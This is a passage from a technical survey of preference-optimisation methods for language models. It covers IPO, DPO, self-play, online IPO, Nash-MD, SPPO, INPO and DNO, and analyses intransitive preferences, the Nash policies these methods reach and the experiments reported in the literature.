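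IPO can also be derived from reward modelling. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as classification, in which the reward difference r(y_w) − r(y_l) predicts which response won. The logistic loss leads to DPO and the squared loss ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) − 1 )² leads to IPO. With pairs drawn independently from μ, the reward that minimizes the squared loss is 2w(y) plus a constant. The paper omits the factor of two, which only rescales τ.

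DPO's assumption turns out to matter less for the ranking than one might expect. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make the derivative of the logistic loss zero, so they reproduce every response's average win rate against the data:

Σ_y′ μ(y′) σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = w(y).

The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score. With independent pairs, full coverage and finite scores, DPO and IPO therefore rank the responses in the same order relative to the reference, even when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

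DPO and IPO differ in how far they move the policy. For margins near zero, the Bradley–Terry score is about four times the average margin, so DPO at a given τ acts roughly like IPO at τ/4. On the three-response example with even data and τ = 0.1, DPO gives about (0.80, 0.001, 0.20), compared with (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) for IPO. C beats the DPO policy 66% of the time.

This makes one result reported by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues puzzling. They tested both methods on four responses, of which the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response, while DPO favoured the first, which they attribute to its 99% win rate against the second. But when all pairs are compared equally often, the fourth response has an average win rate of 0.69, against 0.50 for the first, so DPO's exact minimiser also ranks the fourth response highest.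 The logistic loss alone therefore does not explain the result, though the sampled comparisons or incomplete training may.

### What least squares does with a cycle

A policy has one log-ratio for each response, so h sums to zero around any loop: h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) = 0. The margins in the example are 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. They sum to 0.7, so no policy can fit all three.

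Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, had already worked out what least squares does in this situation. They wanted to rank items such as films from incomplete and inconsistent ratings. In their method, each item is a point in a network, and each compared pair is a link that carries a flow equal to the strength of the preference. They fit one score per item so that score differences come as close as possible to the flows. The flows then split into two parts:

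P(y beats y′) − 1/2 = ( w(y) − w(y′) ) + R(y, y′).

The first part comes from scores and can't contain a loop. The second, R, is the residual, and it circulates: for each response, the average of R(y, y′) over opponents from μ is zero, so whatever a response gains against some opponents it gives back against others. The two parts are orthogonal, which means that their squared sizes, weighted by how often each pair appears, add up to the squared size of the original margins. For evenly spread data, the example gives

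| Comparison | Margin | Difference in average win rate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| B over C | 0.100 | −0.133 | 0.233 |
| C over A | 0.200 | −0.033 | 0.233 |

The residual on every edge is one third of the loop's total of 0.7. The squared residuals add up to 78% of the sum of the squared margins, so the policy doesn't learn most of what the raters expressed.

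Removing the residual entirely would not change the trained policy. A would then beat B 66.7% of the time and C 53.3% of the time, and C would beat B 63.3% of the time. These preferences are transitive and A beats both rivals, so the Nash policy would always answer A. One could also reverse the cycle, so that B beats A 56.7% of the time, A beats C 76.7% and C beats B 86.7%. The original preferences and these two variants all have the same average win rates of 0.567, 0.400 and 0.533. IPO therefore trains the same policy, (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) at τ = 0.1, on each of them. DPO also produces the same policy for all three.

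On the original preferences, this policy puts the most weight on A, the response that the Nash policy weights least. It wins 53.8% of the time against the even mix in its data but, as before, loses to C 59.5% of the time. With a weaker penalty of τ = 0.01, the IPO policy answers A 97% of the time and its loss rate against C rises to 69%, whereas no response beats the regularised Nash policy more than 50.4% of the time at that setting.

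In a balanced cycle, where each response beats the next by the same margin, every response has an average win rate of one half if the data are spread evenly across the responses. The trained policy is then the same as the reference policy, which is also the result IPO would give if raters had no preferences.

Jiang and colleagues propose using the size of the residual to judge how far to trust a ranking. A developer could compute it before training, but it reveals a cycle only if the data include every comparison in that cycle, and it can be nonzero even when there is no cycle. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, all three margins are 0.5, but scores that put A above B by 0.5 and B above C by 0.5 would put A above C by 1. The least-squares fit therefore leaves a residual of 1/6 on each comparison. Fitting log-odds instead removes the residual if and only if Bradley–Terry holds,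 so the measured inconsistency depends partly on the scale.

Averaging can also mislead when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A is a Condorcet winner, so the Nash policy always picks it. But when the data covers all three answers evenly, B's average win rate is 0.66 because it almost always beats C, a weak answer that a good opponent would never give. A's average is only 0.51, so IPO raises B the most.

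### The data policy as the opponent

μ does not appear in L_IPO. The opponent enters only through the responses in the dataset, so a developer who changes how responses are collected also changes the opponent. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that holding one player in the game at μ turns the other player's regularised payoff into IPO's objective.

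When preferences satisfy Bradley–Terry, a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent, so changing μ affects how far apart IPO places the responses but not their order. DPO does better in this case because, with full coverage, it recovers the same scores from any μ. When preferences form a cycle, changing μ can also change the order. The table below uses the three-response example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference.

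| Data policy (A, B, C) | Average win rates | IPO policy | Best reply and its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| even mix | 0.57, 0.40, 0.53 | (0.52, 0.10, 0.38) | C, 59.5% |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.46, 0.48, 0.52 | (0.25, 0.30, 0.45) | A, 53.1% |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.38, 0.54, 0.51 | (0.10, 0.51, 0.38) | A, 63.0% |
| Nash policy, (0.14, 0.29, 0.57) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | A, 56.7% |
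| regularised Nash policy, (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) | 0.48, 0.44, 0.54 | (0.28, 0.20, 0.52) | C, 53.6% |

The raters' preferences are identical in every row, yet each of the three responses ranks first for at least one dataset. More data from the same source wouldn't change this, because the figures already assume unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

In the row for the Nash policy, the data come from the solution of the original game. Every response ties against that policy, so only the KL penalty remains and IPO returns the reference. If the data come from the regularised Nash policy instead, IPO returns that same policy, because it is its own best response. But a developer can't collect such data without already having the solution. Online IPO, introduced by Calandriello and colleagues, instead draws fresh pairs from the policy as it trains. A later method, self-improving robust preference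 optimisation (SRPO), seeks to remove the dependence on μ by solving for the opponent.

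## Letting one policy play both sides

With a stored dataset, the opponent stays fixed while the policy diverges from it. In self-play, the opponent is the policy itself, so it improves whenever the policy does, and only one network needs training. Self-play needs new comparisons throughout training, because every update changes the policy's responses. Developers therefore usually get these comparisons from a trained preference model instead of raters.

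### Why one learner is enough

Suppose a learner plays T rounds with policies π₁, …, π_T. In round t, each response y earns P(y beats π_t), its win rate against the learner's own current policy. The learner's average regret is the amount by which the best single response, given in every round, would have outscored it:

R = max_y (1/T) Σ_t P(y beats π_t) − (1/T) Σ_t P(π_t beats π_t).

Every policy ties with itself, so the last term is exactly one half. A win rate is an average over the opponent's responses, so averaging it over rounds gives the win rate against the average policy π̄ = (π₁ + … + π_T)/T. Therefore

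R = max_y P(y beats π̄) − 1/2,

which is the exploitability of π̄. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero whatever payoffs it faces, so any such algorithm solves the preference game by playing against itself. With a KL penalty, the regularised exploitability of π̄ is at most the average regret rather than equal to it, because the KL divergence is convex.

Swamy and colleagues derive the result using two identical learners, which stay identical because the game is symmetric. If the algorithm uses random numbers, both learners get the same ones. An older theorem by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire then bounds the duality gap by the sum of the learners' average regrets, which are equal.

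The guarantee applies to the average policy, and the individual policies can be much worse. Suppose a learner in the three-response example always answers A for one round, B for two and C for four. Those policies have exploitabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. Their average over the seven rounds is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), which is the Nash policy, so no single response would have won more than half the time against them.

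The standard no-regret algorithm is Hedge, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its payoff:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η P(y beats π_t) ).

The step size η sets how fast the policy moves. This version needs every response's win rate in every round. Swamy and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a learner that draws two responses and sees one comparison. The learner raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, dividing each change by the probability of drawing that response. The estimates are right on average, but when a response with a one-in-a-million chance is drawn, the division makes its change a million times larger. For language models, the practical method uses win rates as rewards in an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. No regret bound is known for training a large neural network this way, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee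 its outcome.

### Rewarding each response by its share of wins

The practical algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), draws k responses to a prompt and has the preference model compare every pair. The reward of each response is its average result against the others:

r(y_i) = (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ i} P(y_i beats y_j).

If four responses form a clear ranking, they earn rewards of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If instead three of them beat each other in a cycle and all beat the fourth, the three earn 2/3 each and the fourth earns 0. The algorithm then raises the probability of all three without choosing among them. A reward model can score a single response, whereas SPO needs at least two responses to every prompt.

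SPO's theorem applies to the average of all the policies, but the practical algorithm returns whichever one does best on validation data. To use the average, a developer would have to store every version of the network and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the networks' weights is easier, but it doesn't average their probabilities.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models, and used formulas to generate the preferences. They compared SPO with a method that trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and kept updating it with new comparisons. Both methods used the same policy-training algorithm.

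The intransitive experiment used cycles over three options, built from three groups of raters who each cared about only one pair. Changing the group sizes changed the Nash policy, which could be computed exactly. After 50 million steps, SPO's choices, averaged over the whole run, matched the Nash policy almost exactly, though a learner that kept cycling through the options could produce the same averages. The reward-model method converged to a single option. Updating the reward model more often, which should bring the method closer to SPO, made training unstable.

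A second intransitive test shows such circling. A simulated four-legged robot walks on a plane, and a run loses to one that ends in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. Runs also score better the further they end from the centre, up to a radius of 10. By symmetry, a good solution should spread its end points evenly around a circle. The robot covered the circle only over the course of training, by sweeping around it repeatedly, so at any one time an opponent one slice ahead could probably have beaten it. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to this test, because when two runs both end beyond the radius of 10, their two scores can never sum to 1. The preference code printed in the paper gives each order of comparison 0.3 for distance, plus either 0 or 0.7 for angle.

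The remaining tests had no cycles:

| Preference | Result for SPO against the reward-model method |
|---|---|
| The run with the higher true reward wins | As good or better, with about 1 million comparisons against 2.5 million |
| The same, with some labels flipped at random | Similar on some tasks, clearly worse on others |
| High reward wins, but only if the last quarter of the run stays under a limit | Better |

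When labels are flipped, a reward model has an advantage because it averages over many comparisons, while SPO uses each result individually. The last test favoured SPO by design, because the reward model scored each moment of a run separately and so could not represent a limit on one part of the run.

### Online IPO

The squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO) can also train a policy through self-play. Let L_μ(π) denote the IPO loss of policy π on pairs drawn from μ. As the previous section showed, its minimiser is the best response to μ. In online IPO, Calandriello and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy, so that μ = π, and label them with a preference model. They then take a gradient step on L_μ(π) while treating μ as a constant (a stop-gradient). The gradient therefore includes how changing π affects the loss on the sampled pairs, but not how it affects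 which pairs are sampled.

Training stops changing π once π minimises the loss on its own samples. At that point, π is the best response to itself, which is the fixed-point condition for the regularised Nash policy.

The equivalence with self-play also holds away from the solution. Averaged over labels, the loss on a pair is

h(y, y′)² − h(y, y′) ( 2P(y beats y′) − 1 ) / τ + 1/(4τ²).

The gradient of h(y, y′) is ∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′). Averaging over y′ turns P(y beats y′) into P(y beats π) and h(y, y′) into the log-ratio of y minus a constant. Constants have no effect, because Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1. What remains is

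∇L = −(4/τ) Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y) ( P(y beats π) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ).

The sum is the gradient of the player's regularised payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Descending the loss therefore moves the policy, on average, in the same direction as self-play. Calandriello and colleagues get a factor of 2/τ because their derivation counts each pair in only one order. Their code multiplies the loss by τ, which stops the gradient from growing as τ shrinks.

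Gradient estimates from single samples can still differ. A plain policy-gradient method adjusts the probability of one response per comparison, while online IPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of the other. Using both responses can make the gradient less noisy. Calandriello and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this reduction in noise, but it depends on the network and the preference model, and they don't show that language models meet it.

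They call the regularised Nash policy "the minimiser of the online IPO objective", which is true only in a limited sense. The policy minimises the loss on data that it generated itself, and those data change with every update, so no single function is minimised throughout training. Letting the gradient pass through the sampling as well would define a single function, but its minimum would be at a different policy. In the three-response example, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the loss at the regularised Nash policy is 24.7. The loss is only 22.1 for a policy that answers A 80% of the time, B 20% of the time and C almost never, although always answering C beats that policy 64% of the time. Its loss is lower because it rarely generates the comparisons that it would fit badly.

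Since the loss can fall while the policy gets worse, developers need another measure of progress, such as win rates against earlier versions. Without a fixed objective, they also can't rely on the usual argument that gradient descent converges because each small step lowers the same function.

### Why online DPO stops elsewhere

DPO can train on its own samples in the same way, but it generally doesn't stop at the regularised Nash policy. Its loss is stationary when, for every response y,

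Σ_y′ π(y′) σ( τ h(y, y′) ) = P(y beats π).

At the regularised Nash policy, τ h(y, y′) equals the difference between the win rates of y and y′ against π. Let w be the highest win rate of any response against π. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4 and the win rates average one half, so for the response with win rate w, the left side is at most 1/2 + (w − 1/2)/4. The left side can therefore equal w only if w is one half, in which case every response ties with π and π is the reference policy.

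Calandriello and colleagues prove the case with two responses and note one exception, a balanced cycle with a uniform reference policy. The argument above covers any number of responses. Their exception is consistent with that argument because the solution in that case is the reference policy.

Online IPO and online DPO can have different stationary points even when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose one of two responses wins 90% of the time, with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference. At online IPO's stationary point, the better response is 55 times as likely as the other. For online DPO the ratio is 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. This is the ratio in the standard RLHF solution, which Calandriello and colleagues show is a stationary point of online DPO whenever Bradley–Terry holds, as it always does with two responses.

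Much of the gap arises because the two methods scale τ differently, though. For win rates near one half, σ(4x) is close to 1/2 + x, so online DPO with a penalty of 4τ has nearly the same stationary point as online IPO with a penalty of τ. In the three-response example, the win rates against the regularised Nash policy differ by less than 0.1, and DPO at τ = 0.4 almost reproduces IPO's solution at τ = 0.1. A developer who tunes τ separately for each method may therefore see little difference between their stationary points unless some responses win by wide margins.

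### Playing against a mixture with the reference

Munos and colleagues change the opponent slightly. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that take multiplicative steps like those of Hedge. Each round begins with a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

The next policy is a step from this mixture towards responses that beat it:

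π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp( η P(y beats π_mix) ).

Nash-MD uses the mixture π_mix as both the starting point for each step and the opponent. Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game also starts each step from π_mix, but it measures win rates against the current policy, π_t. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and the reference, so it doesn't have to store earlier policies. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of shrinking steps, the last policy itself converges to the regularised Nash policy.

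The schedule begins with ητ = 1, so the first opponent is the reference alone and the first step is a full best response to it. The reference's share then falls to 2/3, 1/2 and so on. In the three-response example with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the first three policies are (0.52, 0.10, 0.38), (0.42, 0.09, 0.49) and (0.36, 0.10, 0.55). The solution is (0.28, 0.20, 0.52).

For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy-gradient version, Nash-MD-PG. It draws y from π and y′ from a mixture proportional to π^(1−β) π_ref^β, then updates the policy along

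∇log π(y) ( P(y beats y′) − 1/2 − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ).

The mixing weight β is now a separate setting. At β = 0 the method is self-play, and at β = 1 it trains a best response to the reference. Sampling whole responses from the mixture is infeasible, so the implementation mixes the two models' logits one token at a time. This gives a somewhat different distribution from the original mixture, because each token's probabilities are normalised separately.

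IPO-MD, from Calandriello and colleagues, draws both responses from the mixture and applies the IPO loss to them. For β above zero, its expected gradient differs from that of Nash-MD-PG, which averages over responses from π rather than from the mixture. The two methods still have the same fixed point, π_β, which is the best response to its own mixture with the reference:

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y beats π_mix) / τ ).

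Raising this to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β gives

π_mix(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( (1 − β) P(y beats π_mix) / τ ).

So the mixture is the Nash policy of the regularised game with penalty τ/(1 − β) instead of τ. With β = 0.125 the penalty is 14% higher, and with β = 0.5 it doubles.

However, the trained policy is π_β, which isn't the Nash policy of either game. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.5 in the three-response example, the mixture is (0.34, 0.22, 0.44), which solves the game at τ = 0.2. The trained policy is (0.33, 0.13, 0.54). Always answering C beats the trained policy 55.3% of the time and beats the τ = 0.1 regularised Nash policy 53.6% of the time. A developer who wants the exact solution of a known game could deploy the mixture, which requires running two models, or reduce β towards zero during training.

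The same calculation shows why Nash-MD needs a shrinking step size η. If η stays constant, the algorithm's fixed point is the one above with β = ητ, and the error disappears only as η goes to zero.

### The summarisation test

In 2024, Calandriello and colleagues compared six online methods on summarising news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters and started from a model already trained to write summaries. Most of the methods learned from a preference model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. The reinforcement-learning baseline used a reward model of the same size. They trained each method with three random seeds, then used Google's PaLM 2 language model to compare every run of one method with every run of the other, on 2,000 prompts per comparison.

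| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | IPO-MD's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% | – |
| Online DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SLiC, a similar method with a hinge loss | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning on a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

The standard deviation across seed pairings was 2.4 percentage points for online IPO against IPO-MD, so the test doesn't show which is better. In most cases, their lead over the other methods was several times the standard deviation.

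The margin over reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the baseline's penalty after 10,000 steps of training, but trained the other methods for up to 30,000 steps and kept the checkpoint of each that did best against that baseline. The online versions of IPO and DPO also clearly beat their offline versions, but Calandriello and colleagues caution that the setting strongly favours online methods because the starting model already writes good summaries.

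The methods ranked differently in an earlier experiment by Munos and colleagues on a similar task. Policy-gradient self-play, which has the same expected direction as online IPO, won only 48.9% of comparisons with a reinforcement-learning baseline. Nash-MD-PG with β = 0.125 beat self-play 59.2% of the time. Munos and colleagues used one set of training settings for all the game-based methods, while Calandriello's team tuned each method separately. Munos and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the discrepancy. If so, tuning can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

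The values of τ are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Online IPO worked best at τ = 1 and Nash-MD-PG at 0.008, although the two methods address nearly the same game. At τ = 1, the fixed-point equation implies that the solution makes no response more than e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the reference does, so its win rate against any opponent is at most 2.7 times the reference's. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, the reference won 1% of comparisons with a reinforcement-learning model trained at the same penalty as the later baseline. If the two baselines were about equally strong, the exact solution at τ = 1 would win less than 3% of comparisons with the later one, yet the trained policy won 79%. The code may have used a different scale for τ, for instance by averaging log-probabilities over tokens, or the evaluation may have favoured each model's most likely answers instead of sampling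 normally.

The results therefore show that online IPO trained this model effectively, but they are weak evidence about whether it reached the equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues infer from the wins that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash solution than the other methods. But exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, and the test included only five opponents. The test also did not examine intransitivity, since the average win rates put all six methods in a consistent order.

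### When the players are not interchangeable

The proof for a single learner relied on one fact about preferences: every policy ties with itself. This holds for all policies only if P(y beats y′) and P(y′ beats y) sum to 1 for every pair of responses, which developers can ensure by averaging a judge's verdicts over both orders of presentation.

Differences between the players' payoffs are harder to fix. If only one player is penalized for moving away from π_ref, as in the game that Zhang and colleagues study, the best policy differs between the two players. A copy of the learner is then the wrong opponent, and the learner's regret no longer measures exploitability. The same problem arises if the players have different reference policies or different values of τ.

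The players may also have different roles, as when one model writes questions designed to provoke a bad answer and the other tries to answer well. A policy for asking questions can't be copied into the answering role. A standard way to make such a constant-sum game symmetric is to have each player prepare a policy for each role, then assign the roles by coin toss. One network could hold both policies if the prompt specified its role, and the no-regret argument would apply to the combined game. The network would still have to learn two behaviours, so sharing it would save memory more than it would make the task easier.

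Symmetry also fails if one player sees the other's response before choosing, as when a second model receives a draft and tries to improve on it. The second player's policy then maps each draft to a reply, while the first player's is still a distribution over drafts. In the three-response example, the second player answers A with C, B with A, and C with B, winning 70%, 90% and 60% of the time. Randomising no longer protects the first player, who does best by always answering C and wins 40% of the time. The Nash policy (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) wins only 30% against this opponent. Self-play with independent samples would not reveal this weakness, because neither response depends on the other.

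## Self-play updates written as regression

Online IPO needs fresh responses and labels at every gradient step. Another family of methods works in rounds. In each round, the policy generates a large batch of responses, a preference model or another judge compares them, and the policy trains on the results as a stored dataset. Each round has a target policy with a known formula, so training within a round is regression.

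### The mirror-descent step

The target is the Hedge update from the previous section, also called multiplicative weights. It is a mirror-descent step, written here with its normaliser:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( η P(y beats π_t) ) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_y π_t(y) exp( η P(y beats π_t) ).

This is the best-response formula with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of τ. The new policy is therefore the best response to the current one for a player penalized for moving away from it. In the three-response example, a step of η = 10 from the even mix gives (0.52, 0.10, 0.38), which is the best response found earlier at τ = 0.1.

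Each exact step produces a policy that beats its predecessor. The identity for J(π) gives the margin:

P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) − 1/2 = ( KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1}) ) / η.

When preferences form a cycle, a policy can beat its predecessor after every update and still end up where it started. For example, if C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, the policy can move from A to C, then to B and back to A. Win rates against earlier versions therefore aren't enough to show that a policy is approaching the solution.

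For the regularised game, the step also pulls towards the reference:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) π_t(y)^(1−ητ) exp( η P(y beats π_t) ).

If ητ = 1, the factor π_t(y)^(1−ητ) equals 1 and the step becomes a full best response to π_t, so the policy can jump around a cycle indefinitely. A smaller η prevents these jumps.

A language model can't carry out either step exactly, because Z_t sums over every possible response and each win rate averages over every response the policy might give. The methods differ mainly in how they handle these two quantities.

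### A target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, take the logarithm of the unregularised step:

log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y) ) = η P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t.

Their method, SPPO, fits the left side to the right by least squares. It replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2 and the win rate with an estimate P̂:

L_SPPO(π) = E over y from π_t of ( log( π(y) / π_t(y) ) − η( P̂(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ) )².

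The update raises the probability of responses that beat the policy more than half the time, lowers it for those that win less than half the time, and leaves it unchanged for those that win exactly half the time.

To justify the constant, Wu and colleagues assume that a fair coin decides the preference between each pair of responses. Every response then wins about half its comparisons, and log Z_t approaches η/2. For other preferences, η/2 is a lower bound, because the average win rate is one half and the exponential is convex. The error is at most η²/8, so the approximation is good when steps are small. In the example with η = 10, log Z_t is 5.21 rather than 5. Meeting all three SPPO targets would require probabilities that add up to 1.24, which is impossible, so the best fit is (0.50, 0.12, 0.38) instead of (0.52, 0.10, 0.38).

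Wu and colleagues used η = 1000 in their experiments, and the approximation fails badly at that value. Suppose half of the policy's responses win 60% of the time and the other half win 40%. The exact step changes their log-probabilities by +0.7 and −199.3, but SPPO's targets are +100 and −100. The +100 target is impossible because responses that already hold half the probability can at most double it. How far the policy moves in a round must therefore depend heavily on the learning rate and the length of training, as well as on η.

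At the start of a round the constant does no harm. The log-ratio is still zero there, and the gradient of the loss is

−2η Σ_y π_t(y) ∇log π(y) ( P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ).

Descending this gradient moves the policy in the direction of ordinary self-play, and replacing 1/2 with any other constant would not change its average. Wu and colleagues therefore describe SPPO as a policy-gradient method that collects its samples once per round.

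SPPO estimates a response's win rate by averaging its results against all K responses sampled for the prompt. This includes a tie with itself, which multiplies the estimated margin by (K − 1)/K. The main experiments use K = 5, so the judge compares ten distinct pairs per prompt. Estimating from only the best and worst of the five responses barely changed the length-adjusted benchmark score, from 28.5% to 28.3%, but lowered the unadjusted score from 31.0% to 28.2%. This comparison gives little evidence about the effect of drawing fewer samples, because both versions drew five.

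### Pair differences and single comparisons

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, remove both difficult quantities at once. Their method, INPO, starts from the regularised step and subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another. Define

h_t(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − ητ log( π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ) − (1 − ητ) log( π_t(y) / π_t(y′) ).

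The normaliser cancels, and the target policy satisfies

h_t(y, y′) = η( P(y beats π_t) − P(y′ beats π_t) ).

A single label can replace the two win rates for the same reason as in IPO, provided that both responses are independent draws from π_t. This gives

L_INPO(π) = E over recorded comparisons of ( h_t(y_w, y_l) − η/2 )².

At ητ = 1, this is the IPO loss on samples from the current policy. At τ = 0, the reference policy drops out, and the loss fits the same step as SPPO without approximating Z_t. In between, staying near π_t stabilizes the updates, while staying near π_ref limits how far the policy can exploit flaws in the judge.

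A single network trained this way can also respond to all its past versions without storing them. If training starts from π_ref, repeated exact updates make log( π_{t+1}(y) / π_ref(y) ) a weighted sum of the response's win rates against every version so far, plus a constant. The version from k rounds ago has weight η(1 − ητ)^k. Zhang and colleagues use this update to prove that the last policy converges, assuming exact updates and bounded log-ratios.

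In their experiments, however, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did not draw pairs independently. According to their preprint, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and a knockout tournament picked the best and the worst. For K responses, the tournament needs a number of comparisons proportional to K, while SPPO needs a number proportional to K². But the label replacement relies on independent pairs. If the best response wins 55% of the time against the policy and the worst 45%, the correct target for h_t is 0.1η. When the judge always orders that pair the same way, the loss pulls h_t towards 0.5η, five times the correct target. SPPO's experiments also trained on only the best and worst responses, but its target for each one is that response's own estimated win rate, so the selection doesn't distort the targets in this way.

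Wu and colleagues object to pair differences on other grounds. A loss on differences fixes only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can meet the target by making both less likely, as long as the rejected response falls further. SPPO gives each response its own target. This matters when training uses one pair per prompt, as both teams did. With full coverage, the differences and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determine the policy exactly, so the objection doesn't apply.

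### Direct Nash optimisation on paper and in practice

Corby Rosset and colleagues introduced direct Nash optimisation (DNO) in 2024. The name covers two algorithms, which Tsai, Nanda and colleagues compare in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026).

The analysed algorithm fits the unregularised step with a logistic loss. Using h_t with τ = 0, it treats σ( h_t(y, y′) / η ) as the predicted chance that y is the better response, and trains it by cross-entropy towards

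σ( P(y beats π_t) − P(y′ beats π_t) ).

The loss is smallest when the prediction matches the target, which happens at the mirror-descent step. Since the target is correct for each pair separately, the pairs can come from any source, but the method requires knowing the win rates. The usual guarantee for no-regret learning applies, so the average of all the policies approaches a Nash policy.

DNO-Prct, the version of the algorithm used in practice, avoids computing win rates. In each round the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and a stronger model, the teacher, supplies one more. An annotator, usually the same strong model, scores all of them against a rubric. Pairs whose scores differ by enough then go into the ordinary DPO loss, with π_t as the reference, along with a share of the pairs from earlier rounds.

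The justification is that a large gap makes the target close to 1, where cross-entropy reduces to the DPO loss. But two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the target can be no higher than σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the win rates by a constant and adjust the loss coefficient to match, which leaves the exact step unchanged. Tsai and colleagues point out that a large gap in rubric scores is not necessarily a large gap in win rate, and they did not measure how good the approximation is. Also, when a pair always has the same winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as h_t grows, so it has no minimum at the mirror-descent step or anywhere else, and the size of each update depends on when training stops.

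The rubric also prevents cycles among the new pairs for a prompt, because it gives each response one number and a preferred response must have a higher number than a rejected one. The exact step also assigns one number to each response, but that number is a win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. A rubric score is not measured against a specific opponent, although the annotator sees all the candidates together and may score them relative to one another.

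### Other penalties, opponents and samples

RSPO, a 2026 method, replaces the KL penalty with one of the developer's choice. If the penalty is τR(π), the step becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η( P(y beats π_t) − τ ∂R/∂π(y) ) ),

with the derivative taken at π_t. For KL(π ‖ π_ref), this gives back the regularised step above. Reversing the divergence to KL(π_ref ‖ π) adds τ π_ref(y)/π_t(y) to the win rate instead. If τ = 0.1 and a response has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability, the usual penalty is worth 0.46 of win rate to it, while the reversed one is worth 10. The reversed penalty therefore works much harder to keep the policy from dropping answers that the reference gives.

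*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO) as an extension to several players, whose opponents can be earlier versions of the policy or different models. The win rate in the exponent becomes an average over those opponents. If the opponents are earlier versions, only the current policy needs training, but the judge has to compare its responses with those of several models.

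Nan and colleagues themselves change which responses the policy learns from. INPO can only learn about responses that its own policy happens to give. In the regularised solution, a response can have up to e^(1/τ) times the odds it has under the reference, relative to another response, so an answer that the reference almost never gives may still be important. They construct a game in which INPO, with n pairs per round for T rounds, has a probability of at least 1 − δ of staying a fixed distance from the solution throughout, as long as

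4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^( 1/(4τ) ).

At τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows about 1.8 billion pairs without real progress. At τ = 0.1, it rules nothing out. The bound describes a worst case rather than a typical prompt.

Their remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), keeps the regularised step and a squared loss on pair differences, but it pairs responses from earlier policies with responses from an explorer, a policy chosen to expose parts of the game that the data cover poorly. It also adds a term to the loss that rewards the new policy for giving the learner's own recent responses, which keeps the exploration from destabilising it. ENPO no longer needs exponentially many samples, but the explorer is a second policy, so ENPO loses some of the simplicity of self-play. A variant called BENPO adds an explicit exploration bonus and has a stronger guarantee, but it requires further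 computations that the theory assumes are possible. For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer with a surrogate. They report consistent gains over the RLHF and Nash baselines they tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

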